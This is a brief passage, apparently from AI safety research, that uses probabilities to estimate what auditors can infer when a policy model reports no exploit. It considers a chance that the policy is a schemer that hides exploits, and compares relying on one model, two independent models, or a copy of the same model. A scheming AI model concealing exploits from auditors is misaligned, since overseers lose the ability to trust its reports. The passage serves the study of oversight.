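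How much auditors can learn from the policy's silence therefore depends on how trustworthy the policy is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an environment contains an exploit the policy could find, and a 20% chance that the policy is a schemer that would hide it. Even if an honest policy would report every such exploit, the chance that there is one falls only to 17% when the policy reports nothing. If a second, equally able model with an independent 20% chance of scheming also reported nothing, the chance would fall to about 4%. If the second model were a copy of the first, the chance would stay at 17%.
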